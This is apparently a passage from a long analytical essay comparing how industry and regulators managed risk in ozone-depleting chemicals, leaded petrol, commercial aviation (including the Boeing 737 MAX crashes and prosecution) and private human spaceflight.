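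The ozone layer is recovering slowly because old CFCs last so long. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In November, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

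A single year's ozone hole shows little about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. One of the scientists involved estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

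The treaty also has gaps. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are far higher, and that at current levels they would delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Many of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. NOAA estimates that compliance will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Measurements of one such gas, HFC-23, still don't match what countries report. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties to the treaty responded by encouraging countries to share their data voluntarily.

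### Why lead took so much longer

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 1923 | about 1930 |
| Public warning of the main danger | 1925 | 1974 |
| First national limits in the United States | 1973 order, upheld in 1976 | 1978 |
| End of legal sales for the main uses | 1996 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 worldwide |
| Main source of research after the warning | the manufacturers, until the 1960s | mostly governments and universities |
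| Could the manufacturers sell a substitute? | no | yes |

The lead companies had less excuse than the CFC makers. They knew by 1924 that their additive could kill, and prominent doctors warned them that exhaust fumes might be harmful. They didn't know how much IQ children would lose, but the laboratory they financed was unlikely to find out. The CFC makers had no warning of harm for over forty years. When scientists did raise the alarm, the companies couldn't control the research, because NASA and other public bodies had their own satellites, aircraft and scientists.

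Producers also had less to lose from a phase-out of CFCs, because the companies losing the old market could win the market for substitutes. A phase-out of lead moved business from Ethyl to refiners and the makers of catalytic converters, so Ethyl fought it. General Motors no longer owned any of Ethyl and had cars to sell that couldn't run on leaded petrol. In both cases, a firm that had helped to create the problem supported the phase-out once it suited the firm's business.

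Lawsuits did little to speed up either correction. The sellers were easy to identify, since only a few companies made either product and for many years Ethyl was the only American seller of the lead additive, but it was hard to prove who had been hurt. Suppose CFCs increase skin cancer in a country by 5%. Of every 105 patients, 5 are ill because of CFCs, but nobody can tell which 5. Civil courts generally require proof that the product more likely than not caused the illness, and the chance for each patient is less than 5%. All 105 would lose, and the manufacturers would pay nothing for the 5 cases they caused. A product must at least double the risk of a disease before its victims can win under this test. A child who lost 3 IQ points to petrol fumes has an even weaker case, since nobody knows what the child would have scored otherwise.

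This problem is separate from the limit on a firm's assets. Even with unlimited assets, Ethyl and DuPont would have had no financial reason to worry about this external cost. Courts could make firms pay in proportion to the risk they add, but they rarely do. They have come closest with lead paint, which is still on the walls. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to cities and counties in California, about forty years after the United States banned lead paint in homes.

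## Airlines and aircraft makers

An airliner crash is a very different kind of harm from leaded petrol. The public hears about it within hours, investigators can usually find the cause, and the dead include the airline's own customers and crew. Investors own the big American airlines and Boeing, which shares the market for large airliners with Airbus. Three European governments own about a quarter of Airbus. The safety record of commercial flying is the strongest argument for letting private firms run a dangerous technology, but governments deserve part of the credit because nobody can sell an airliner or fly passengers in it without a government's permission.

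### The safety record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that someone boarding a commercial flight would die in an accident or attack. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide figures:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
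| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of dying on a flight has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. In the safer countries, including the United States, China and most of Europe, it is now about 1 in 80 million. Each person in a car driven 1,000 miles in the United States has roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying, about 400 times the risk of a flight in those countries.

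IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, up from 244 in 2024. More than three-quarters of them died in two accidents, an Air India crash in Ahmedabad and a collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington. Because the crash of one full aircraft can double a year's death toll, the accident rate is a steadier measure of safety. The 2025 rate was about the same as the ten-year average of 1.31. Most of these accidents kill nobody, so flying can become less deadly while the accident rate stays level. Still, the flat rate is a reason to doubt that the risk will keep halving.

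The industry has done less well at protecting people who aren't on board. Barnett and Reig Torra linked about 4,760 deaths worldwide to the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft, roughly four times as many as crashes and attacks caused between 2018 and 2022. Their separate estimate for the United States suggests that most of the dead were people whom passengers later infected. Airliners also emit about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $190 a tonne, the EPA's 2023 estimate, the damage is nearly $40 per passenger, and airlines pay for very little of it. Nobody can trace an infection or a heatwave to a particular flight, so these harms are more like those from leaded petrol than those from crashes.

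### How a crash becomes a rule

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United had recently begun to let pilots report mistakes without punishment, so the crew reported theirs and the company warned its other pilots. Nobody warned the pilots at TWA, a rival airline. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and flew into the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

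The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, found that pilots and controllers understood such clearances differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, clarified the rules. Within weeks it also ordered airlines to fit large aircraft with an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

The FAA then set up a national version of United's reporting scheme. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots might not report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty, although this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The scheme has collected more than two million reports. If it had existed in October 1974, TWA's pilots might have learned of United's near miss in time.

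The alarm measured only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it could give little warning of steep terrain ahead. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet had only about 12 seconds' warning before the plane hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. A private manufacturer was already developing a version that compared the aircraft's position with a terrain map and could give about a minute's warning. Large American airlines began installing it voluntarily, and in 2000 the FAA made it compulsory.

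The NTSB doesn't regulate airlines, so it can freely criticise the FAA, which does. It publishes its findings, unlike the nuclear industry's peer inspectors, and the law bars the use of its conclusions about cause in lawsuits for damages. But it can only recommend changes. After a fire on an airliner in 1988, it asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in a common type of cargo hold. The FAA decided that they would cost too much. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a jet belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline, and killed 110 people. The FAA required the equipment two years later. Investigations can also take too long. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes IATA's concern that late investigations hold back safety improvements.

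Certification is supposed to catch problems before anyone dies. The FAA must approve each new design, each aircraft built to it and each airline, and pilots need a licence and training for the type they fly. (Rockets that carry paying passengers need no comparable safety certificate.) A manufacturer must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which usually means less than one chance in a billion per flight hour. The world's airliners fly roughly 80 million hours a year, so if they all had one fault exactly at that limit, it would cause a crash about once every 12 years. The manufacturer's calculations depend on assumptions, including how quickly pilots will respond when something fails.

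### Separating the market from the regulator

Self-interest alone doesn't make flying safe. Private pilots risk their own lives in a crash, but in the United States they have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, roughly a hundred times the rate for the world's airliners. They fly simpler aircraft than airline pilots do, with less training and under fewer rules.

In 1988 Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that an airline's shares fell by only about 1% after a serious accident, a loss well below the total harm. Insurance covered much of the cost, and they found little sign that, before deregulation, passengers avoided an airline after an accident. Even after a crash, passengers can't easily tell which airline is likely to have the next one.

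Differences between countries suggest that aircraft makers don't deserve most of the credit either. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and the risk per boarding in the worst group was 36.5 times that in the best. Airlines in both groups fly Boeing and Airbus jets, although poorer airlines often have older aircraft. Weaker regulators, worse airports and less training probably explain much of the gap. Private ownership isn't necessary for a good record, since China is in the safest group and its largest airlines are state-owned.

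Private firms invented much of the safety equipment, and some airlines bought it before regulators required it. Regulators then made the rest buy it, and public bodies passed information between companies that had little commercial reason to help one another. Barnett credits technology and training as well as the FAA and the NTSB, but his study measured the fall in risk without testing what caused it.

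### Profits, competition and deregulation

Until 1978 the federal government also decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then opened the industry to competition but left the FAA's safety rules in place. Some critics expected airlines to save money on safety. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes one of them, Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had harmed safety.

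Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. She followed 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and modelled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as

accidents = *D* × exp(*a* + *bM* + other factors)

where *D* is the number of departures and *M* is the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin prevents the cost of a crash from appearing as its cause. The other factors include flight length, experience, foreign routes and changes affecting the whole industry in each year.

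Rose estimated *b* at −0.969 (standard error 0.537), just short of significance at the usual 5% level. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, one standard deviation in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

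Small airlines seem to account for most of the effect. For them, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. Large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, and she suggests that the FAA may also watch them more closely. However, the accident data were too sparse to rule out an equal effect at airlines of every size. Reports of less serious incidents showed a much sharper difference between small and large airlines, but airlines may differ in how honestly they report those incidents.

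Rose found no rise in accident risk after deregulation. In one version of her model, accidents fell by about 7% a year over the whole period, the same pace Barnett found for deaths. A one-standard-deviation drop in profit would therefore have offset about one year of that decline. So accidents could have kept falling even if competition made flying slightly more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. Deregulation affected all the big American airlines at once, so Rose had no unaffected group to compare them with, whereas Hausman could compare divested reactors with others that kept their old owners. Cheaper tickets must also have saved some lives by attracting people who would otherwise have driven.

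A later study found a more complicated link between profits and safety. Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were less safe when they were close to their financial target, where managers may feel that one small saving will be enough to reach it.

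### How Boeing designed the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner that burned about 15% less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing dropped its plan for an entirely new aircraft and put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. Airlines would get the new model sooner, and pilots who flew older 737s would need little retraining. Limiting retraining mattered so much that Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

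The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount the larger engines higher and farther forward. At steep angles the engine casings produced extra lift, which pushed the nose up and made the controls feel lighter than certification rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

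MCAS originally acted only in sharp, high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. It could activate again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could repeatedly force the nose down.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond in about four seconds. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still treated the fault as one that a crew could handle.

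### What Boeing withheld and what the FAA delegated

A group within the FAA decides how much training pilots need for a new model. The Justice Department found that Boeing deceived this group about MCAS, and that the group therefore based its training decision on incomplete and inaccurate information. Prosecutors also alleged that Boeing left essential details of MCAS out of manuals and training materials, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021). Pilots moving from the older 737 took a short computer course that didn't mention the system.

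The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked their company's work on the agency's behalf, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them. Delegation makes sense because the people who design an aircraft know it best. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But the employees who act for the FAA depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

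A House committee report, quoted in Business Jet Traveler, concluded that Boeing failed in the aircraft's design and the FAA failed in its oversight. Ending delegation would have fixed only part of these failures. The FAA's own staff approved the short training course, and they made that bad decision because Boeing had misled them.

### Two crashes and a grounding

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia triggered MCAS. With help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Their written report left out much of what had happened. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, countered MCAS more than 20 times and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

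Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and mistakes by the crew. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit's appeals ruling on the later criminal case, is therefore too narrow in attributing the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the tail motor. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and European regulators followed, but the FAA waited until 13 March.

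The 737 MAX had made roughly 650,000 flights by then, so it had crashed about three times per million flights, a rate around 15 times the fatal accident rate for all airliners in 2025. American authorities kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

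### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion. According to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021), $1.77 billion of this would compensate airlines, $500 million would go to victims' families and $243.6 million was a penalty. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

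Two days before the agreement was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. In May the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

In May 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The new deal included another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor thought the deal did too little to hold Boeing accountable, but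 ruled in November that he had no power to stop it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. In May, Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reported that the court had refused to rehear it.

Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction for the crashes. According to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, the two funds for families total $944.5 million. That is about $2.7 million for each person killed. Separate lawsuits have produced larger awards. Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter's Death in Boeing Crash* reports that a Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight.

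### Does the 737 MAX refute the record?

The safety record is still good with both crashes counted. The worldwide risk of 1 in 13.7 million already includes them, and they caused more than a quarter of the deaths in that period. The figure of 1 in 80 million for safer countries excludes them, because Indonesia and Ethiopia belong to the riskiest group. This makes the United States look better than it should, since Boeing designed the aircraft there and the FAA approved it.

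The usual economic explanations for carelessness don't fit Boeing well. Boeing could pay for the harm it caused, and its victims were easy to identify. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost it about $20 billion, several times the value of the 346 lives lost, which is about $3.5 billion at $10 million per life. A second sensor check and a day of simulator training would have cost far less. But Boeing's managers were comparing a certain cost with a crash they didn't expect, and some of the people who made the decisions lost very little. The chief executive left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

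Airlines and passengers judge an aircraft mainly by its record, and a new model has none. Until the first crash, they depend on the manufacturer to look for faults and on the regulator to check that it has. Both failed with the MAX, and market pressure made matters worse by rewarding Boeing for avoiding pilot training. The case therefore weakens the claim that customers alone can make flying safe, but it is weaker evidence against private manufacturers working under an informed and independent regulator. In September 2025, six years after the second crash, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for further violations, including interfering with the independence of safety officials.

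## Rockets and human spaceflight

People fly on rockets so rarely that the safety record is much harder to judge than that of airliners. Only governments sent people into space until 2004, when the privately funded SpaceShipOne carried a pilot just past the edge of space. Since 2020 SpaceX, a company Elon Musk founded in 2002, has taken most American astronauts to orbit. Private rockets have made spaceflight much cheaper and more frequent. Their passengers sign a form accepting the risk of death, but the flights can also endanger people in airliners below, who haven't agreed to any risk from them.

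### Buying launches instead of rockets

For the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, NASA set the design, owned the vehicles and paid contractors to build and maintain them. Most of the contracts were cost-plus, meaning NASA repaid the contractor's costs and added a fee. In 2006 NASA tried a different arrangement for sending cargo to the International Space Station, offering companies fixed payments for reaching milestones and later for each delivery. The companies designed and owned their rockets, could sell launches to other customers, and had to cover any cost overruns.

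NASA extended this approach to flying astronauts in 2014, with contracts worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. Boeing has since lost more than $2 billion on its capsule, Starliner. Under a cost-plus contract, taxpayers would have paid most of that.

Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that the Shuttle had cost $54,500 for each kilogram it could carry to low orbit, compared with $2,720 for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. This comparison overstates SpaceX's advantage, because the Shuttle also carried up to seven people and the Falcon 9 figure assumes a load that the rocket can lift only if SpaceX discards the booster. If the booster flies back for reuse, the load drops to about 17.5 tonnes and the cost rises to roughly $3,500 per kilogram. Jones put the average for rockets between 1970 and 2000 at $18,500 per kilogram, so a fivefold saving is a fairer estimate.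 SpaceX hasn't passed all of that saving on to customers. One of its executives said in 2020 that a launch cost the company $28 million, less than half of what it charged.

The United States launched 22 rockets in 2016 and 180 in 2025 (Root, 2026, *Why SpaceX stock can get a boost from Trump’s space traffic rules*). Falcon 9 made 165 flights in 2025 (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*), and most of them carried SpaceX's own internet satellites. By the end of that year, Falcon 9 had flown more than 550 times, losing two missions in flight and a third on the launch pad. Practice probably explains much of this reliability, since about a third of the rockets in use since 2000 failed on their first flight.

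Public money and expertise made much of this possible. NASA paid SpaceX $396 million towards developing Falcon 9 and the first Dragon capsule, and the capsule's heat shield is based on a NASA material. In 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, NASA also signed a $1.6 billion contract with it for cargo flights. But private development seems to have been much less expensive. In 2011, NASA used its cost model to estimate that it would have spent about $4 billion developing Falcon 9 in its usual way, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million. Fixed payments also limited NASA's losses on bad choices. NASA had spent $32 million on Rocketplane Kistler, another company in the cargo programme, when it dropped the company for failing to raise enough private money.

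### Crew safety

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), no commercial spaceflight had killed a government astronaut, a paying passenger or a bystander as of May 2025. A test flight in 2014 killed one crew member. SpaceX had flown seven private crews in its Crew Dragon capsule by the end of 2025. In October 2026 it launched its 14th crew for NASA, as WXXI News' *New space station crew launches from Florida on SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule* (2026) reported. The table leaves out the October flight because that crew is still in orbit.

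| Vehicle | Operator | Flights with people | Fatal flights | Highest plausible fatal rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | NASA | 135 | 2 | 4.6% |
| Crew Dragon | SpaceX | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| Starliner | Boeing | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| New Shepard (suborbital) | Blue Origin | 17 | 0 | 16% |
| SpaceShipTwo (suborbital, rocket-powered flights) | Scaled Composites, then Virgin Galactic | 19 | 1 | 23% |

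The last column is an exact version of the rule of three, extended to vehicles that have had accidents. It shows that the private flights are weak evidence of safety. A vehicle with the Shuttle's average fatal accident rate of 1.5% would have a 74% chance of completing 20 flights safely. The Shuttle itself completed 24 flights before its first fatal accident. Crew Dragon would need about 200 flights without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than the Shuttle's average. It is unlikely to fly that many. NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Launches Crew For NASA On Retiring Dragon Capsule* (2026) reports that NASA has ordered at least four more crew flights through 2030, and that SpaceX intends to move its business to a larger rocket, Starship.

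Crew Dragon's design is better evidence of its safety than its flight record is. The capsule sits on top of the rocket, away from falling debris, and has engines that can carry it clear if the rocket fails. The Shuttle had neither advantage. Crew Dragon's rocket has also flown hundreds of times without a crew. Before the first crewed flight, NASA estimated the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 276 per mission.

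Such estimates have been badly wrong before. In the 1980s, Shuttle managers put the chance of losing a vehicle at about 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the first Shuttle loss, found that engineers put it nearer 1 in 100, and NASA later calculated that the risk on the earliest flights had been about 1 in 10. Safety equipment can be dangerous too. In April 2019, an empty Crew Dragon exploded on the ground during a test of its escape engines.

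### Challenger and Columbia

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a freezing night, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the joints between each booster's segments would seal too slowly in the cold to hold back burning gas. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 12°C, the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

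NASA's booster managers attacked this advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and they approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had a strong case but presented it badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage, which made the link with cold obvious. O-rings were damaged on all four launches below 18°C, but on only three of the 20 warmer launches.

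At that meeting, engineers at Thiokol, the private contractor, wanted to wait, but NASA, the public agency, pushed to launch. NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised Congress frequent, cheap flights. Thiokol's managers had a commercial reason to please NASA, because they were negotiating the next booster contract and NASA was considering a second supplier. After the accident, Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees and kept the work.

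The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in 1996 that nobody had knowingly gambled with the lives of Challenger's crew. Each time a Shuttle returned with damaged O-rings, managers became more confident that such damage was acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Managers also came to accept the loss of foam insulation, which broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank on many flights. In January 2003 a piece hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue them, and the damaged Shuttle broke up on its way home, killing another seven people.

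### SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane for tourists. Scaled Composites, a subsidiary of the defence company Northrop Grumman, built and tested the first one for Virgin Galactic. Its tail could swing upwards to slow the descent, and a lock held the tail in place until then. On 31 October 2014, during a test over California, the co-pilot released the lock when the craft was flying at about 0.8 times the speed of sound, instead of waiting until it reached 1.4. The air forced the tail up and tore the craft apart. The co-pilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

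The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Scaled Composites for failing to consider that a single human error could destroy the vehicle. The company had assumed that trained pilots would release the lock at the right time, much as Boeing later assumed that pilots would respond correctly to its faulty software. A simple device that keeps the lock closed at dangerous speeds would have prevented the accident, and Virgin Galactic fitted one to the next vehicle.

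The board also criticised the FAA, which had approved the test flights. The company's analysis of hazards from human error did not meet FAA rules. The FAA issued a waiver that the company hadn't asked for, then failed to check that the company was taking the precautions the waiver relied on. Some FAA staff told investigators that their managers pressed them to approve applications quickly and blocked technical questions that seemed unrelated to public safety.

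### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner launched with its first crew, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, on 5 June 2024. Both of its earlier test flights, which carried no crew, had problems. As Starliner approached the space station with Wilmore and Williams aboard, five thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control of its movement, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*. Helium was also leaking from the propulsion system, but the crew managed to dock.

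Boeing thought Starliner could bring its two astronauts home safely. NASA disagreed and sent it back empty in September 2024. It landed intact, although another thruster failed on the way down. The astronauts waited for a Crew Dragon and returned in March 2025, after 286 days on a trip that was supposed to last about ten. NASA could be cautious because it had paid two companies to do the same job, whereas shuttle managers who doubted their vehicle had no other to use. This is a good argument for competition.

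Michigan Public (2026) reported that NASA released its investigation in February 2026 and classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That category includes Challenger and Columbia, but also accidents that cause only a few million dollars of damage. ExecutiveGov's *NASA Sets Boeing Starliner Flight Return Plan* (2026) reports that the investigators made 61 recommendations and linked the loss of control to thrusters running outside the limits for which Boeing had qualified them. The system for leaving orbit also lacked the backup that NASA required.

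The investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted this. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it," he said in a statement that Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* quotes. (Isaacman had paid for and flown on two private SpaceX missions before taking the job, so he is not the most neutral critic of Boeing.)

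Fixed prices may have contributed to Starliner's problems, because Boeing had to pay for every extra test. But SpaceX had the same kind of contract, for less money, and produced a capsule that works. The penalty for failure has also been lighter than expected under the contract. NASA cut its firm order from six flights to four in November 2025, but it now plans to buy the other two because it wants a second supplier. Starliner's next flight, without a crew, could come as early as December 2026, and it won't carry a crew again before 2028.

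### The learning period

NASA decides what protection its astronauts need and writes those requirements into its contracts. Private passengers have no comparable customer setting requirements for them, and since 2004 a congressional moratorium known as the learning period has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people on board. The agency can restrict a design or practice that has already caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call. It also sets some rules for crew training and checks that vehicles work as intended, mainly to protect people outside them.

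Private passengers must give signed informed consent before they fly. The operator must first tell them in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle. Several states also shield operators from most lawsuits by passengers who have signed.

Congress meant the learning-period moratorium to end in 2012 but has repeatedly extended it in response to lobbying, and it now expires on 1 January 2028. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that the FAA expected in 2023 to need about five years to write a final rule, and that major industry groups wanted more time to gain experience and develop voluntary standards.

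*ASD Learning Period and Informed Consent*, a paper by the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development, compares the arrangement to early aviation, when companies improved their aircraft quickly before the government began regulating them. It argues that rules should prohibit practices that have proved unsafe, not ones that officials only imagine are unsafe. The argument has some merit, because spacecraft designs differ greatly and an early rule could force companies to keep an inferior one. But aircraft makers learned from thousands of flights, and there have been only a few dozen private spaceflights in over twenty years. The SpaceShipTwo accident was also foreseeable without flight data, because aircraft designers had been guarding against single human errors for decades.

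The case for the learning period is strongest for rich tourists who understand what they are signing. They receive the benefit and bear most of the risk, like parachutists who jump for fun. Their consent is worth less if only the company knows how dangerous the vehicle is, and SpaceShipTwo's customers couldn't have known about the lock.

### Insurance and government cover

Bystanders have more legal protection. Before a launch, the FAA calculates a "maximum probable loss", the largest damage to outsiders that it thinks has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The company must insure for that sum, up to $500 million. The government covers successful claims above the insurance, up to roughly $4 billion in today's money. Beyond that the company is liable again, unlike the owner of an American reactor, who owes nothing above the nuclear liability cap.

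SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification* explains that government indemnification against third-party claims began in 1988 to encourage a new industry. Congress has kept extending it, most recently to September 2028. The government has never had to pay, and it has not fully committed to paying, because the law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs* makes payment depend on Congress providing the money.

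The $500 million maximum is small compared with the loss from the worst plausible accident. If debris destroyed an airliner with 283 passengers, the loss at $10 million per life would be more than $2.8 billion, and the company's insurance would cover less than a fifth of it. The FAA's calculation of the insured amount may also be unreliable. Congress's audit agency has urged the FAA to review its method, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Urges FAA Update Methodology For Third Party Launch Indemnification*.

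### Starship debris over the Caribbean

On 16 January 2025, SpaceX launched Starship, the most powerful rocket ever built, on its seventh test flight from Texas. It exploded more than eight minutes later, and burning pieces fell over parts of the Caribbean for about 50 minutes. An airliner with 283 passengers flew through a possible debris zone that day.

In *We're Too Close to the Debris*, Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) used flight-tracking data to identify 21 planes that appeared to turn sharply to leave or avoid the danger zone. Three flights carrying about 450 people went through the closed area, according to FAA records described in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. Two of the flights had declared fuel emergencies. JetBlue's pilots were told that continuing to San Juan would be at their own risk. Elsewhere, a controller had to intervene to stop two aircraft from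 colliding.

The same records show that SpaceX didn't immediately report the explosion through the official hotline, and that controllers in Miami first heard of it from pilots who could see the debris. The emergency no-fly zones also covered only American airspace with radar, which left a gap where planes could still fly. SpaceX called the article misleading and said it had put no aircraft at risk. Iberia, one of the airlines involved, said the debris had already fallen when its plane passed through.

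Outsiders can't settle the argument because the FAA won't release SpaceX's estimates of where the debris landed. The agency blacked out most of the company's accident reports before giving them to journalists, partly at SpaceX's request, according to ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. The unredacted parts show that SpaceX used holidaymakers' videos to help track the debris.

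The FAA closed the gap in international airspace before the next Starship flight, on 6 March, which also ended in an explosion. Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* reports that the FAA diverted 28 aircraft, put 40 in holding patterns and delayed 171 departures. Before the third flight of the year, in May, the agency nearly doubled the area it closed in advance. The larger closure makes a collision less likely, but airlines and their passengers pay for the delays, not SpaceX.

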